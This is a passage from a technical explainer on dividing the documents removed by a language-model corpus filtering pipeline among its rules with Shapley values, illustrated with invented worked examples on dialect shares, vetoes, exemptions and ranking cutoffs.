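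Two filters can also overlap despite a low correlation when one flags far fewer documents than the other. Dolma's filter for personal information masks details such as email addresses in 0.02% of documents. If a second filter flagged 15% of documents, including all of these, the correlation between the two would still be only about 0.03, because nearly all the documents that the second filter flags contain no such details.

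The most serious problem for attributing changes in a group's share is that a correlation over a whole corpus is almost entirely about the largest groups. In the invented pool, the correlations between the rules' flags are:

| Pair | All documents | Dialect A only |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist and length | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Blocklist and stop words | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Length and stop words | 0.28 | 0.14 |

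The length rule's overlap with the blocklist reverses its effect on dialect A, even though the middle column suggests that the two rules are almost unrelated. The blocklist flags half of the 20 documents that the length rule flags in the dialect. Among the other 900 documents, the two rules flag none in common, which cancels most of the correlation.

When a dialect is as rare as African American English is in C4, a correlation between two filters within that dialect can almost disappear in the corpus as a whole. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1% of a corpus, and two filters both flag the same half of its documents. In the rest of the corpus, each flags 10% of documents, independently of the other. The correlation is 1 within the dialect but less than 0.005 across the corpus. Switching off either filter alone would bring back none of the dialect's documents but 9% of all the others. A larger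 sample wouldn't reveal the overlap, because the overall correlation really is that low. Soldaini and colleagues already computed each of their three sets of correlations from 20 to 43 million documents.

They also checked two filters, one at a time, for bias against varieties of English. They tested the language filter on the International Corpus of English, which contains speech and writing from nine countries. At the threshold used for Dolma, the filter correctly identified every document as English. Because it flagged none of these documents, it would also remove none of them in a larger pipeline, whatever other rules were on, provided that no earlier rule edited the text.

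For the toxicity filter, they compared Reddit forums devoted to different places and found that the fraction of comments it flagged differed by less than 5% between any two. That is reassuring about the filter alone, but a filter that flags every group at the same rate can still lower one group's share if it overlaps with the other filters less in that group than elsewhere, as in the example of the two rules that each remove 20% of both groups.

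A developer with stored flags can check for this by counting, within each group, how many documents both rules in each pair flag. In a sample of 1,000 documents from a group, an overlap of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Pair counts can miss interactions among three or more rules, so tabulating the full flag patterns for each group is better.

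## How does Shapley attribution divide a change among the rules?

The Shapley value credits each rule with its average effect over all the orders in which the rules could run. These values add up to the total change and don't favour any particular order. When rules interact, standalone and leave-one-out counts don't add up to the total, while sequential counts do but depend on which rule runs first. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 to divide joint earnings among people who had worked together. Here it divides either the documents removed or the change in a group's share among the curation rules.

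### The formula and its axioms

To calculate a rule's value by hand, a developer lists every order in which the rules could be switched on. The rule's value is the average, across these orders, of how much the total changes when that rule comes on.

The invented pool of 1,000 documents has three rules, which can be applied in six orders. The blocklist comes first in two of them and removes 43 documents each time. It comes last in another two, where it removes 28 more. In the remaining two it comes second, removing 33 more after the length rule or 38 more after the stop-word rule. Its Shapley value is the average, (43 + 43 + 28 + 28 + 33 + 38) ÷ 6 = 35.5 documents. The same method gives 120.5 for the length rule and 64 for the stop-word rule, for a total of 220.

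Many orders repeat the same comparison, because only the set of rules already on affects the result. The usual formula therefore adds up over sets instead of orders:

φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the value of rule i, and n is the number of rules. The sum runs over every set S of the other rules, including the empty set. The number of rules in S is s, and v(S) is the number of documents that S removes from the raw pool. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the rules in S are turned on before rule i. The sets of each size have a total weight of 1/n, so with ten rules, a rule's standalone effect makes up a tenth of the average and its leave-one-out effect another tenth.

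The case for this particular average rests on four axioms. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide payments among providers of training data, lists them. Applied to rules and removals, they are:

- Efficiency: the rules' values add up to everything the pipeline removed.
- Symmetry: two rules get the same value if they have the same effect whichever other rules are on.
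- Null player: a rule that never changes the result gets zero.
- Additivity: if a developer calculates values separately for two parts of the pool, they add up to the values for the whole pool.

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all four properties, as *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) notes. Suppose two rules flag the same 100 documents and no other rule flags them. Standalone counts add up to 200 and leave-one-out counts add up to 0, instead of 100, so both violate efficiency. A log attributes all 100 documents to whichever rule ran first, which violates symmetry. The Shapley value attributes 50 to each rule.

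*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* also describes a condition called balanced contributions, under which two players gain or lose equally from each other's presence. In the worked example, the blocklist's value would be 40.5 without the length rule, and the length rule's value would be 125.5 without the blocklist. Each rule therefore loses 5 documents when the other is present, because they split the 10 documents that both flag.

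### A shortcut for pass-all filters

For a pass-all filter whose rules don't edit text, a developer can compute Shapley values directly, without listing orders or sets of rules. Suppose k rules flag a document. As the developer switches the rules on one at a time, the first of those k rules removes the document, and the others have no further effect on it. In a random order, each of the k rules is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/k of the document. Rules that don't flag it get nothing. By additivity, a rule's value for the whole pool is the sum of its shares of the individual documents.

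The blocklist is the only rule to flag 28 documents and one of two rules to flag another 15, so its Shapley value is 28 + 15/2 = 35.5. One pass over the stored flag patterns gives exact values for any number of rules. Tokens can be attributed the same way, by dividing each document's token count by k, the number of rules that flag it.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Standalone | Shapley, dialect A | Shapley, others |
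|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 28 | 35.5 | 43 | 17.5 | 18 |
| Length | 95 | 120.5 | 146 | 12.5 | 108 |
| Stop words | 41 | 64 | 87 | 10 | 54 |
| Sum | 164 | 220 | 276 | 40 | 180 |

In this kind of filter, a rule's Shapley value always lies between its leave-one-out and standalone counts. All three give a rule full credit for a document that no other rule flags. If k rules flag a document, where k is at least 2, the standalone count credits each of those rules with the whole document, the leave-one-out count credits each with none of it, and the Shapley value credits each with 1/k of it.

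The choice of count makes little difference when the rules rarely overlap. For the three rules added to FineWeb, the standalone figures double-count only about 4% of tokens. Shapley attribution lowers each rule's figure by at most half of that, so each Shapley value is within about 2 percentage points of the standalone figure. For the three heavily overlapping filters that Mohri and colleagues tested, the Shapley values would add up to at most about half the sum of the standalone figures.

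Economists know the same shortcut from the museum pass problem of how museums should divide the revenue from a pass that admits visitors to all of them. *Order preservation with dummies in the museum pass problem* (Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2023) describes Ginsburgh and Zang's 2003 solution, which splits each visitor's payment equally among the museums that the visitor entered. This split is the Shapley value. A removed document corresponds to a visitor, and the rules that flag it correspond to the museums that the visitor entered. *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (2014) derives a similar formula for networks, and *Sphere of Influence Centrality via Shapley Values* (2026) uses it.

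Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano also discuss a proportional method, which divides the total according to how many visitors each museum had. In the worked example, this would divide the 220 documents in proportion to the standalone counts, giving the blocklist 220 × 43/276 = 34.3. The shares add up to the total, but the method violates additivity. When applied to each group separately, it gives the blocklist 16.7 documents for dialect A and 15.0 for the other dialects, which add up to 31.7 instead of 34.3. Additivity matters in an audit that compares groups because the figures for the groups need to add up to the figure for the pool.

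The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern also arrived at 1/k, using a different definition. Their degree of responsibility depends on how many other things would have to change before an event depended on a given cause. If k rules flag a document, a developer would have to switch off k − 1 of them before the outcome depended on the remaining rule, so that rule's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + (k − 1)), or 1/k.

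Responsibility and the Shapley value differ for complementary rules. In the FLUX pipeline, line cleaning and the word-removal filter remove 6.5 million documents only in combination. Switching off either stage restores all of these documents, so each stage has a responsibility of 1 for each document. The Shapley value assigns half of them to each stage. It also assigns line cleaning the 1,163 documents that line cleaning removed by itself, so the value is 3,251,647 for line cleaning and 3,250,484 for the filter.

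### Why a group's share has no shortcut

The 1/k shortcut works because each document adds one to the total regardless of which others are removed. A share is a ratio, so the effect of removing a document depends on what else is left. Removing one dialect A document from the full pool of 1,000 lowers the dialect's share by 0.09 percentage points. If that document is the last of the 220 to be removed, the share falls by 0.12 points.

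Dividing the change in share therefore requires the share under every combination of rules. The table below shows the calculation of the blocklist's value from the eight shares given earlier.

| Rules on before the blocklist | Share before | Share after | Change (points) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 7.84% | −2.16 | 1/3 |
| Length | 9.37% | 7.92% | −1.45 | 1/6 |
| Stop words | 9.31% | 7.43% | −1.88 | 1/6 |
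| Length and stop words | 8.66% | 7.69% | −0.97 | 1/3 |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives the blocklist a value of −0.72 − 0.24 − 0.31 − 0.32 = −1.60 points, allowing for rounding. The length rule's value is −0.22 and the stop-word rule's is −0.49. The three values add up to the full fall of 2.31 points, from 10% to 7.69%, and the blocklist accounts for 69% of it.

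In the earlier case of two rules that lower a dialect's share only in combination, the Shapley value assigns each rule half of the fall, or −1.15 points.

For shares, a rule's Shapley value does not have to lie between its standalone and leave-one-out effects. The stop-word rule lowers dialect A's share by 0.69 points when it runs alone and by 0.22 when it runs last, but by 0.70, just outside that range, when it follows the length rule. With more rules, enough orderings like this could move the average, which is the Shapley value, outside the range too.

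A developer who wants a measure of disparity that does have a shortcut can divide the gap between two groups' removal rates instead. Dividing the Shapley counts by the size of each group gives:

| Rule | Dialect A | Others | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 17.5% | 2% | 15.5 |
| Length | 12.5% | 12% | 0.5 |
| Stop words | 10% | 6% | 4 |
| Total | 40% | 20% | 20 |

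The length rule accounts for almost none of the disparity by this measure. For a pipeline with dozens of rules, the gap in removal rates is probably the better main figure to report, since anyone can check it with one pass over the flags. The share is still worth calculating when people care about the final mix.

### Computing the values for a real pipeline

The number of combinations doubles with each additional rule. *GRASP* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour to its pretraining data, calls exact evaluation of all subsets computationally prohibitive for routine pretraining pipelines. That is true if evaluating each subset requires training another model, but counting removals requires no training.

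If each document's flags are stored, the documents that survive a set of rules are those flagged by none of them. Twenty rules form about a million sets, and a program can count the survivors of every set with about ten million additions per group, which takes a laptop about a second. Estimation becomes more attractive with thirty rules, which form over a billion sets.

Rules that edit text need more work, because switching one off changes the input to later rules. A developer can still avoid rerunning the pipeline for every combination by running each filter once on every version of the text and storing its flags. Two editing rules and ten filters make 4,096 combinations but only four versions of the text: one with both edits, one with neither, and two with one edit each.

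Even rerunning every combination of steps can be affordable on a sample. At the rate implied by Olmo 3's costs, running all eight steps on a million documents costs about 18 cents, so running all 256 combinations would cost about $46.

Deduplication is harder, because its result depends on the other rules and a random sample misses most copies. One solution is to find clusters of copies in the raw pool, sample whole clusters, and repeat deduplication within them for each combination of rules.

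Reusing intermediate results can speed up reruns further. In *Towards Interactively Improving ML Data Preparation Code via "Shadow Pipelines"*, Grafberger, Groth and Schelter (2024) tested variants of a text-classification pipeline that recomputed only what had changed. These ran at least 4.7 times faster than full reruns, and up to 38 times faster without switching to a model that needs less compute. The test used only 1,000 rows of synthetic data and hand-written optimisations, so a web-scale pipeline might gain more or less.

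If there are too many combinations, permutation sampling gives an estimate:

1. Draw a random order of the rules.
2. Start with every rule off, switch them on in that order, and record the change at each step.
3. Repeat with new orders, and average the changes for each rule.

Each order gives one measurement for every rule. These measurements add up to the total change, so the estimates do too. The standard error of a rule's estimate is σ/√m, where m is the number of orders and σ is the standard deviation of the rule's effect across orders. In the worked example, σ for the blocklist's effect on the share is about 0.50 points. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64 orders, which would give a standard error of 0.06 points here. With 1,000 orders, the standard error would be 0.016 points.

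Pairing each random order with its reverse often reduces the sampling error. A rule that comes first in one order comes last in the other, so high and low measurements tend to cancel. In the worked example, 32 such pairs would estimate the blocklist's value with a standard error of about 0.008 points, compared with 0.06 for 64 independent orders.

Using more orders doesn't reduce the error from having only a sample of documents. With 1,000 documents from a dialect like dialect A, the 17.5 points of the removal rate attributed to the blocklist would have a standard error of about 1 point. To estimate the error for shares, a developer can use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the original sample, with replacement, and recalculates the values each time. If pages from one website resemble each other, the bootstrap should draw whole websites.

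### Interaction indices

A Shapley value is an average, so it can hide effects that differ in direction. The length rule's value of −0.22 points averages effects that range from −0.65 to +0.26. An interaction index helps explain the spread by measuring how much each rule in a pair changes the other's effect.

The interaction measure used earlier compares a pair of rules with no other rules on. Grabisch and Roubens published a more general index in 1999, which averages over the other rules in the same way that the Shapley value does. For rules i and j, it is the weighted average, over every set S of the remaining rules, of:

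v(S, i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S)

This is the effect of rule i when j is on, minus its effect when j is off. The weight of each set is s! × (n − s − 2)! ÷ (n − 1)!. With three rules, the remaining rule is either on or off, and each case has a weight of one half. When v is dialect A's share, the results are:

| Pair | Third rule off | Third rule on | Index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
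| Blocklist and length | +0.71 | +0.91 | +0.81 |
| Blocklist and stop words | +0.28 | +0.48 | +0.38 |
| Length and stop words | −0.01 | +0.18 | +0.08 |

A positive index means that two rules together lower the share by less than the sum of their separate effects. The blocklist and the length rule have by far the largest index, because their small overlap is entirely in dialect A. The length and stop-word rules overlap more but barely interact in their effect on the share.

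The index also has a shortcut for documents removed by a pass-all filter. A document flagged by k rules, where k is at least two, contributes −1/(k − 1) to each pair of those rules. The pair overlaps on the document only if no other rule has already removed it, which has probability 1/(k − 1) by the same reasoning as before. A document with two flags therefore adds −1 to its only pair, while one with three flags adds −1/2 to each of its three pairs.

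### Uses in other fields

The closest parallel to corpus filtering is in clinical trials, where eligibility criteria filter patients and several criteria often exclude the same person. Liu and colleagues introduced Trial Pathfinder in *Nature* in 2021. It applies different combinations of criteria to health records and uses Shapley values to score how each criterion affects the measured benefit of a treatment. For lung cancer trials, relaxing the criteria based on these scores doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the risk ratio for overall survival by 0.05, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*.

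A later application shows the method's appeal and a risk. In *Data-driven trial design*, Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) emulated two trials of the drug dupilumab, one for asthma and one for the lung disease COPD. For COPD, they applied 29 of the original 47 criteria to the records of 388,051 patients, and only 4,333 qualified. They then kept only the nine criteria whose Shapley values indicated that they strengthened the measured effect, which raised the number of eligible patients to 118,739. They calculated confidence intervals for the Shapley values from 1,000 bootstrap samples.

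The paper states that the estimated effects changed by less than 10%, but its figures for COPD show a larger change. With all 29 criteria, the treated patients' rate of flare-ups was 0.51 times that of the comparison group, and with the nine it was 0.35 times. The 0.51 estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.79), so the true change could be small. Still, choosing criteria by the sign of their Shapley values doesn't ensure that the result stays the same.

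In epidemiology, Eide and Gefeller proposed the average attributable fraction in 1995 to divide the cases of a disease among its risk factors. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) gives one of their examples, in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases of chronic cough, and smoking and occupational dust together accounted for 51.2%. If one removes smoking first, dust accounts for the remaining 10.0%. A risk factor's average attributable fraction is the mean of its share over all possible orders of removal, which is the Shapley value.

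Risk factors can also affect each other, much as an editing rule changes the text that a later filter reads. Diet, for example, affects blood pressure. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, therefore simulate how removing one factor changes the others. Using data on ten risk factors for stroke, they found that ignoring these effects can badly bias the figures for particular orders of removal, while the average across orders may be less biased because some of the errors cancel. They recommend sampling at least 1,000 orders.

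Shapley values have also helped to explain automatic data repair, in which a program changes table entries that violate constraints (for example, that one postcode can't belong to two cities). *Explanations for Data Repair through Shapley Values* (Deutch, Frost and colleagues, 2021) measures how much each constraint and each table entry influenced a repair. Exact calculation takes exponential time, so the paper develops approximations. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) notes that this approach treats the repair program as a black box, so it doesn't require knowledge of the program's internal steps. It would therefore also work on a curation pipeline that someone can rerun but not inspect.

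All of these methods assume that the outcome depends only on which members of the group are present. *ShapleyPipe* (Chang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers data preparation steps, whose order also matters. In one test, a classifier's accuracy was 0.743 with three steps in one order and 0.717 with the same steps in another. The method gives each step a separate value for each position in the pipeline, and the values add up to the average gain over all the pipelines considered. Pipelines built from these values for tabular data produced more accurate classifiers, on average, than the other practical methods tested.

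No published study appears to have used Shapley values to divide the removals from a text corpus among its filters. The closest work on language models assigns Shapley values to the data instead of the rules. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) estimates how much pieces of training text help or harm a model, and *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) does something similar for whole datasets of human preferences.

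Corpus reports usually publish counts without any such division. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a small language model, lists its main reasons for rejecting documents and explains that its counts don't measure the causal value of each filter. The 1/k calculation takes little compute, but few developers keep the flag patterns it requires, which may explain the lack of applications to filters.

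### Objections

Mason and Tu quote the criticism that average attributable fractions describe unrealistic scenarios, and this also applies to curation rules. A third of each value in the worked example comes from a pipeline with only one rule, and nobody would train on the resulting corpus. The criticism can be answered for a pass-all filter, because the orders are only a way of dividing shared documents equally. The order in which the rules run doesn't affect the corpus, so there is no reason to credit a shared document entirely to the rule that happened to run first.

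The criticism is stronger when the rules have a natural order. A variant called the asymmetric Shapley value averages only over orders that follow a given sequence. In FLUX, a developer might argue that line cleaning comes before the word-removal filter by design, since the filter exists to check the results of line cleaning. With that order fixed, line cleaning's value falls from about 3.25 million documents to 1,163, and the filter gets the rest. Fixing the order of every rule gives the same values as the pipeline log.

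Mason and Tu likewise favour a fixed order, in which earlier causes come first. This makes sense for a biological sequence such as smoking during pregnancy followed by low birth weight. The order of rules in a pipeline often reflects only which ones run fastest, so anyone who fixes an order should give a reason other than that the program ran that way.

Shapley values also don't predict what will happen if a developer drops a rule. The blocklist's value is 35.5 documents, but dropping it restores only 28. For shares, even the direction can be wrong. The length rule's value is −0.22 points, so a developer who kept or dropped rules by their sign would drop it to help dialect A, but this would lower the dialect's share from 7.69% to 7.43%.

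This objection is correct, but it is an argument against using the Shapley value to predict the effect of dropping one rule. Leave-one-out removal already predicts that effect. Its counts add up to 164, so no set of numbers that adds up to 220 could match them. A developer who plans to drop several rules should calculate the result for that combination, which takes no extra work once the flags exist.

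The most important practical objection is that splitting a rule can change every rule's value. Suppose a developer replaces the stop-word rule with two nearly identical versions that flag the same documents. If the length rule is the only other rule that flags a document, three rules now share the credit for it instead of two, so the stop-word rules together get two thirds instead of half. The corpus stays the same, but the stop-word rules' combined value rises from 64 to 71.7, the length rule's falls from 120.5 to 113.7, and the blocklist's falls from 35.5 to 34.7.

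Splitting a rule into parts that never flag the same document doesn't change any other rule's Shapley value. For example, a length rule can be split into one rule for short pages and another for long pages. But real pipelines contain many closely related rules, especially for repetition, and papers differ in whether they count them as one rule or a dozen.

The remedy is to divide each document first among groups of related rules, then within each group. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2024), in *The museum pass problem with consortia*, analyse this two-stage division for museums that belong to larger organisations. One of their methods splits each visitor's payment equally among the organisations visited, then splits each organisation's share equally among its museums that the visitor entered. If the two stop-word rules form one group, together they get half of any document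 they share with only the length rule, and their combined value returns to 64.

Someone still has to decide which rules belong together, and a different grouping would give different values. The most defensible approach is to group rules by what they test, such as length, repetition or language, before looking at the results. Publishing the flag patterns lets readers try other groupings.

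## How is a removal attributed when rules are combined by score, veto or ranking?

The 1/k shortcut works because every rule in a pass-all filter can remove a document by itself. Many filters instead combine several scores into one decision. A document can then fail because of several middling scores, none of which would have removed it alone.

### Switching off part of a score

Suppose a filter scores each document from 0 to 1 on three criteria and adds the scores with weights of 0.5 for quality, 0.3 for grammar and 0.2 for freedom from profanity. It keeps documents that total at least 0.5. A document that scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0 totals 0.30 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.39, so the filter removes it.

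A developer can switch off a criterion by replacing every document's score on it with a reference score, such as full marks or the pool's average (say 0.5 for quality, 0.7 for grammar and 0.9 for profanity). Or they can drop the criterion and scale up the other weights so that they add up to 1 again.

With full marks as the reference, neutralising any one criterion saves the document, because its total rises to 0.59 or 0.60. No criterion or pair of criteria can remove it without the third. The criteria are therefore complementary, and the Shapley value gives each a third of the removal. The other two references give very different results:

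| Reference | Count | Quality | Grammar | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks | Standalone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full marks | Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full marks | Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | Standalone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | Shapley | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Reweighting | Standalone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reweighting | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
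| Reweighting | Shapley | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

(The reweighting rows assume that a filter with no criteria keeps everything.)

Quality has a negative value under the average reference because the document's quality is above average. With only the profanity criterion on, the total is 0.46 and the filter removes the document. Adding quality raises the total to 0.51, and the filter keeps the document. Under reweighting, the total stays below 0.5 whichever criterion is dropped, though dropping profanity leaves it just below, at 0.4875.

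Deleting a criterion from the code without changing the other weights or the cutoff is equivalent to using a reference of zero, which makes the filter stricter. Without the quality term, for example, even a document with perfect grammar and no profanity would score only 0.5.

The same problem arises when researchers explain a model's prediction by dividing credit among its inputs. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no such method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the reference they used. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a neutral reference may not exist.

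The best reference for curation depends on the question. Full marks is a good choice for finding which faults got a document removed. It is also the closest match to switching off a rule in a pass-all filter, because a rule that is off can't count against a document. For someone who plans to delete a criterion, the best reference is the set of remaining weights and the cutoff they would actually use afterward.

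An average can also be a score that no document has, such as 0.9 when the profanity score is always 0 or 1. A developer could instead draw the replacement at random from the pool. The example document would then get a 1 and be kept nine times out of ten, so profanity's leave-one-out credit would be 0.9. But documents with poor grammar may be more likely to contain profanity. If only 60% of documents with similar quality and grammar scores are free of it, drawing from those would lower the credit to 0.6. Sarpong and Commey note that drawing from the whole pool and drawing from similar documents give the same result in general only when the inputs are independent.

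### Criteria as voters

When full marks are the reference, each criterion deducts points from a total of 1. For the example document, quality deducts 0.20, grammar 0.21 and profanity 0.20, and the filter removes the document if the deductions exceed 0.50. This is a weighted vote on removal, where each criterion's weight is the number of points it deducts.

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, 1954) applied the Shapley value to votes of this kind, including those in the US Congress. Its measure, now called the Shapley–Shubik index, defines a voter's power as the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal, meaning the first to bring the total up to what is needed. In the example, any two criteria deduct at most 0.41, so whichever comes third is pivotal. Each criterion comes third in a third of the orders,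 so each has a power of one third.

A rule's power to remove a document need not be proportional to the amount it deducts. Suppose another document has the same grammar and profanity scores but only 0.2 for quality, so that quality deducts 0.40. Quality and either of the other rules can now remove the document, but grammar and profanity can't remove it together. Quality is pivotal in two thirds of the orders, although it makes up just under half of the total deduction, and grammar and profanity are pivotal in a sixth each. Shapley and Shubik warned that the structure of a voting system can hide a bias its designers didn't intend, and the weights in a filter can mislead in the same way.

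The deductions differ between documents, so the attribution must be calculated separately for each one. With 25 criteria, that means checking about 33 million combinations per document. If the deductions are rounded to hundredths, a program can instead count how many combinations of each size produce each total, which takes roughly a hundred thousand additions.

### Vetoes

A veto removes a document regardless of its score. Suppose the example document, with its total of 0.39, also comes from a blocked website. The three scoring criteria get no leave-one-out credit, because improving any one score would not bring the document back. The veto gets none either, because without it the document would still fail on its score. If the document had scored 0.7, the veto would get all the credit under every method.

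The Shapley value for the document that scored 0.39 depends on how many rules the score counts as. If the score is one rule and the veto another, each gets half the credit. If the three criteria count separately, the veto gets three quarters and each criterion a twelfth, because the criteria matter only in orders where all three come before the veto. Splitting the score this way halves its combined credit. Splitting the stop-word rule into two near-copies raised its combined credit, because either copy could remove a document alone. Dividing the credit first between the score and the veto, then among the criteria, keeps the score's combined credit at half.

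Some filters consist entirely of vetoes. After its rule-based stage, *CuraWeb* rates documents for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes any that fall below the threshold on any one criterion. This cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Although a model produces the scores, this is still a pass-all filter, so the 1/k shortcut applies. The four criteria probably overlap a lot, since an incoherent page will often be badly written too.

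### Exemptions

An exemption, the reverse of a veto, protects some documents from other rules. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) found in *Nemotron-CC* that a standard set of heuristic filters removed 18.1% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as high quality. They therefore stopped applying those filters to documents that their own quality classifiers rated highly.

In a test on 13 crawls, the filters cut the text from 1,804 to 1,380 billion tokens, and the high-quality part from 127 to 104 billion. They removed 18% of the high-quality tokens and about 24% of the others, which is not much more.

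An exemption has a negative effect on removals. If it had covered exactly those 127 billion tokens, it would have saved 23 billion of the 424 billion that the filters removed:

| Count (billion tokens removed) | Heuristic filters | Exemption | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 424 | 0 | 424 |
| Leave-one-out | 401 | −23 | 378 |
| Shapley | 412.5 | −11.5 | 401 |

In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on one collection of European Portuguese pages, mostly from news and government sites. It kept only 0.4% more documents than the heuristic filters alone, so they dropped it to save processing time. This result is closer to Nemotron-CC's than the 18.1% figure suggests, because that figure is a share of high-quality tokens only. Measured against all the text that survived filtering, Nemotron-CC's 23 billion tokens are a gain of 1.7%. The comparison is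 still rough, because the 1.7% counts tokens and the 0.4% counts documents, and the classifiers and rules differ.

Vinagre and colleagues had much more success with an edit. Deleting short and repeated lines before filtering raised the number of surviving documents in the same collection from 9.19 million to 10.94 million. The edit's leave-one-out removal is therefore −1.75 million documents, which is negative, as it is for an exemption.

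Exemptions can also cause two groups to lose different shares of their documents even when the removal rule flags both at the same rate. Suppose a length rule flags 20% of documents in each of two dialects, and a classifier exempts 50% of documents in the first dialect and 10% in the second, regardless of length. The first dialect loses 10% of its documents and the second loses 18%. The log would list all of these removals under the length rule.

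Some exemptions cover only part of a pipeline. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) lets a page with a maths or code score above 0.3 skip the later filters, including one that removes pages where more than 60% of words contain no letters. The page must still pass the first set of filters, which removes pages with fewer than 50 words or too much repetition. For example, a 40-word page of equations could qualify for the exemption but violate both the length rule and the letters rule. Treating the exemption as a fixed part of the pipeline attributes the removal entirely to the length rule. Treating it as another rule that can be switched off gives Shapley values of 5/6 for the length rule, 1/3 for the letters rule and −1/6 for the exemption. The first approach is simpler for auditing the filters, but the second is needed to measure the exemption's effect.

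Nemotron-CC scores document quality with three classifiers. Each classifier ranks the documents and sorts them into 20 bins, and a document's final score is its highest bin from any of the three. A low rating from one classifier therefore doesn't lower the score of a document that another rates highly.

For such a score, the kept documents are easier to divide than the removed ones. Su and colleagues compared two classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, on one crawl. Together, the classifiers rated 11.36 million documents as high quality. FineWeb-Edu's alone chose 4.02 million, DCLM's alone chose 6.18 million, and both chose 1.15 million. If a filter kept every document that either classifier chose, the 1/k shortcut would credit FineWeb-Edu's with 4.60 million kept documents and DCLM's with 6.76 million.

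### Ranking cutoffs

A ranking cutoff keeps a fixed share or number of documents instead of those above a fixed score. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on English and French language models, describes keeping the top 10% of an English web corpus by classifier score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes keeping the top nine quality tiers, which held 45% of web tokens. Dropping an earlier rule changes which documents enter the ranking, so it can change whether the cutoff removes documents that the rule did not directly affect.

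Suppose a pool has 100 documents and a blocklist removes 20, none of them in dialect A. A classifier ranks the other 80 and keeps the top 10%, which is eight documents. The two lowest-ranked of those eight are in dialect A. Without the blocklist, the 20 documents return to the pool, and five of them outrank all eight.

| | Blocklist on | Blocklist off, frozen cutoff | Blocklist off, refitted cutoff |
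|---|---|---|---|
| Documents ranked | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Kept from the original 80 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Kept from the returning 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total kept | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Dialect A documents kept | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When the blocklist is turned off, a frozen cutoff keeps the same minimum score, so the five high-scoring documents return and nothing else changes. A refitted cutoff keeps the top 10% of the larger pool, or ten documents, so the five that return push out three of the original eight, including both in dialect A. The blocklist's leave-one-out removal for dialect A is then −2. The blocklist keeps those two documents in the corpus by removing their competitors, even though its test result for each of the dialect's documents never changes.

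Removing the blocklist can also admit documents that it never flagged. If all 20 returning documents had scored below the top ten of the original 80, a refitted cutoff would have kept the original eight and admitted two more from that 80.

The total kept rises from eight to ten in both cases, so with a refitted cutoff the total shows only how many documents the blocklist removed before the ranking. If the developer kept a fixed number of documents instead of a percentage, the total wouldn't change. The developer therefore has to match the two corpora document by document, as in any leave-one-out test.

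Refitting the cutoff shows what corpus the developer would get, while freezing it isolates the rule's direct effect. The difference between the two results is displacement, through which dialect A loses two documents in the example. Reporting both results shows whether a group gains or loses because of a rule's own tests or because of competition. Gowtham and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 0.025119 on the DCLM classifier's score in one version of FLUX. Such a cutoff acts as a frozen one if a developer derives it from a percentile of an earlier corpus and then does not change it.

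If a filter ranks documents by a weighted sum, giving them all the same reference score on one criterion adds the same amount to every total. The order is therefore the same whether that score is full marks, the average or zero. Scaling up the remaining weights doesn't change the order either, so all these choices keep the same documents once the cutoff is refitted.

Dropping a score may also change the weights on the others. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined up to 25 quality scores in a weighted sum and kept the top-ranked text. To choose the weights, they trained hundreds of small models on data selected with random weights, then fitted a model to predict which weights would work best. A developer who drops one score could keep the other 24 weights or refit them, and refitting may produce a different corpus. Zhuang and colleagues also fixed the proportion of text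 from each source, so dropping a score could change which documents they took from a source but not how much text.

### Filters with criteria for a language model

Some filters use a language model to score each document against written criteria. *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) also has a language model write and revise the filter itself. Its filters select recordings of coding agents at work to use as training examples. Each filter has three parts: fixed rules, a rubric that a model uses for scoring, and a policy that combines the results into one number. The paper's main tests kept the 1,000 highest-scoring recordings.

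They first examined a handwritten filter with six criteria by dropping each criterion in turn and measuring how the ranking of 200 recordings changed. Two criteria barely affected the ranking, because nearly every recording got the same score on each. One of these compared an agent's fix with a reference fix, but the scoring model hadn't been given the reference fixes.

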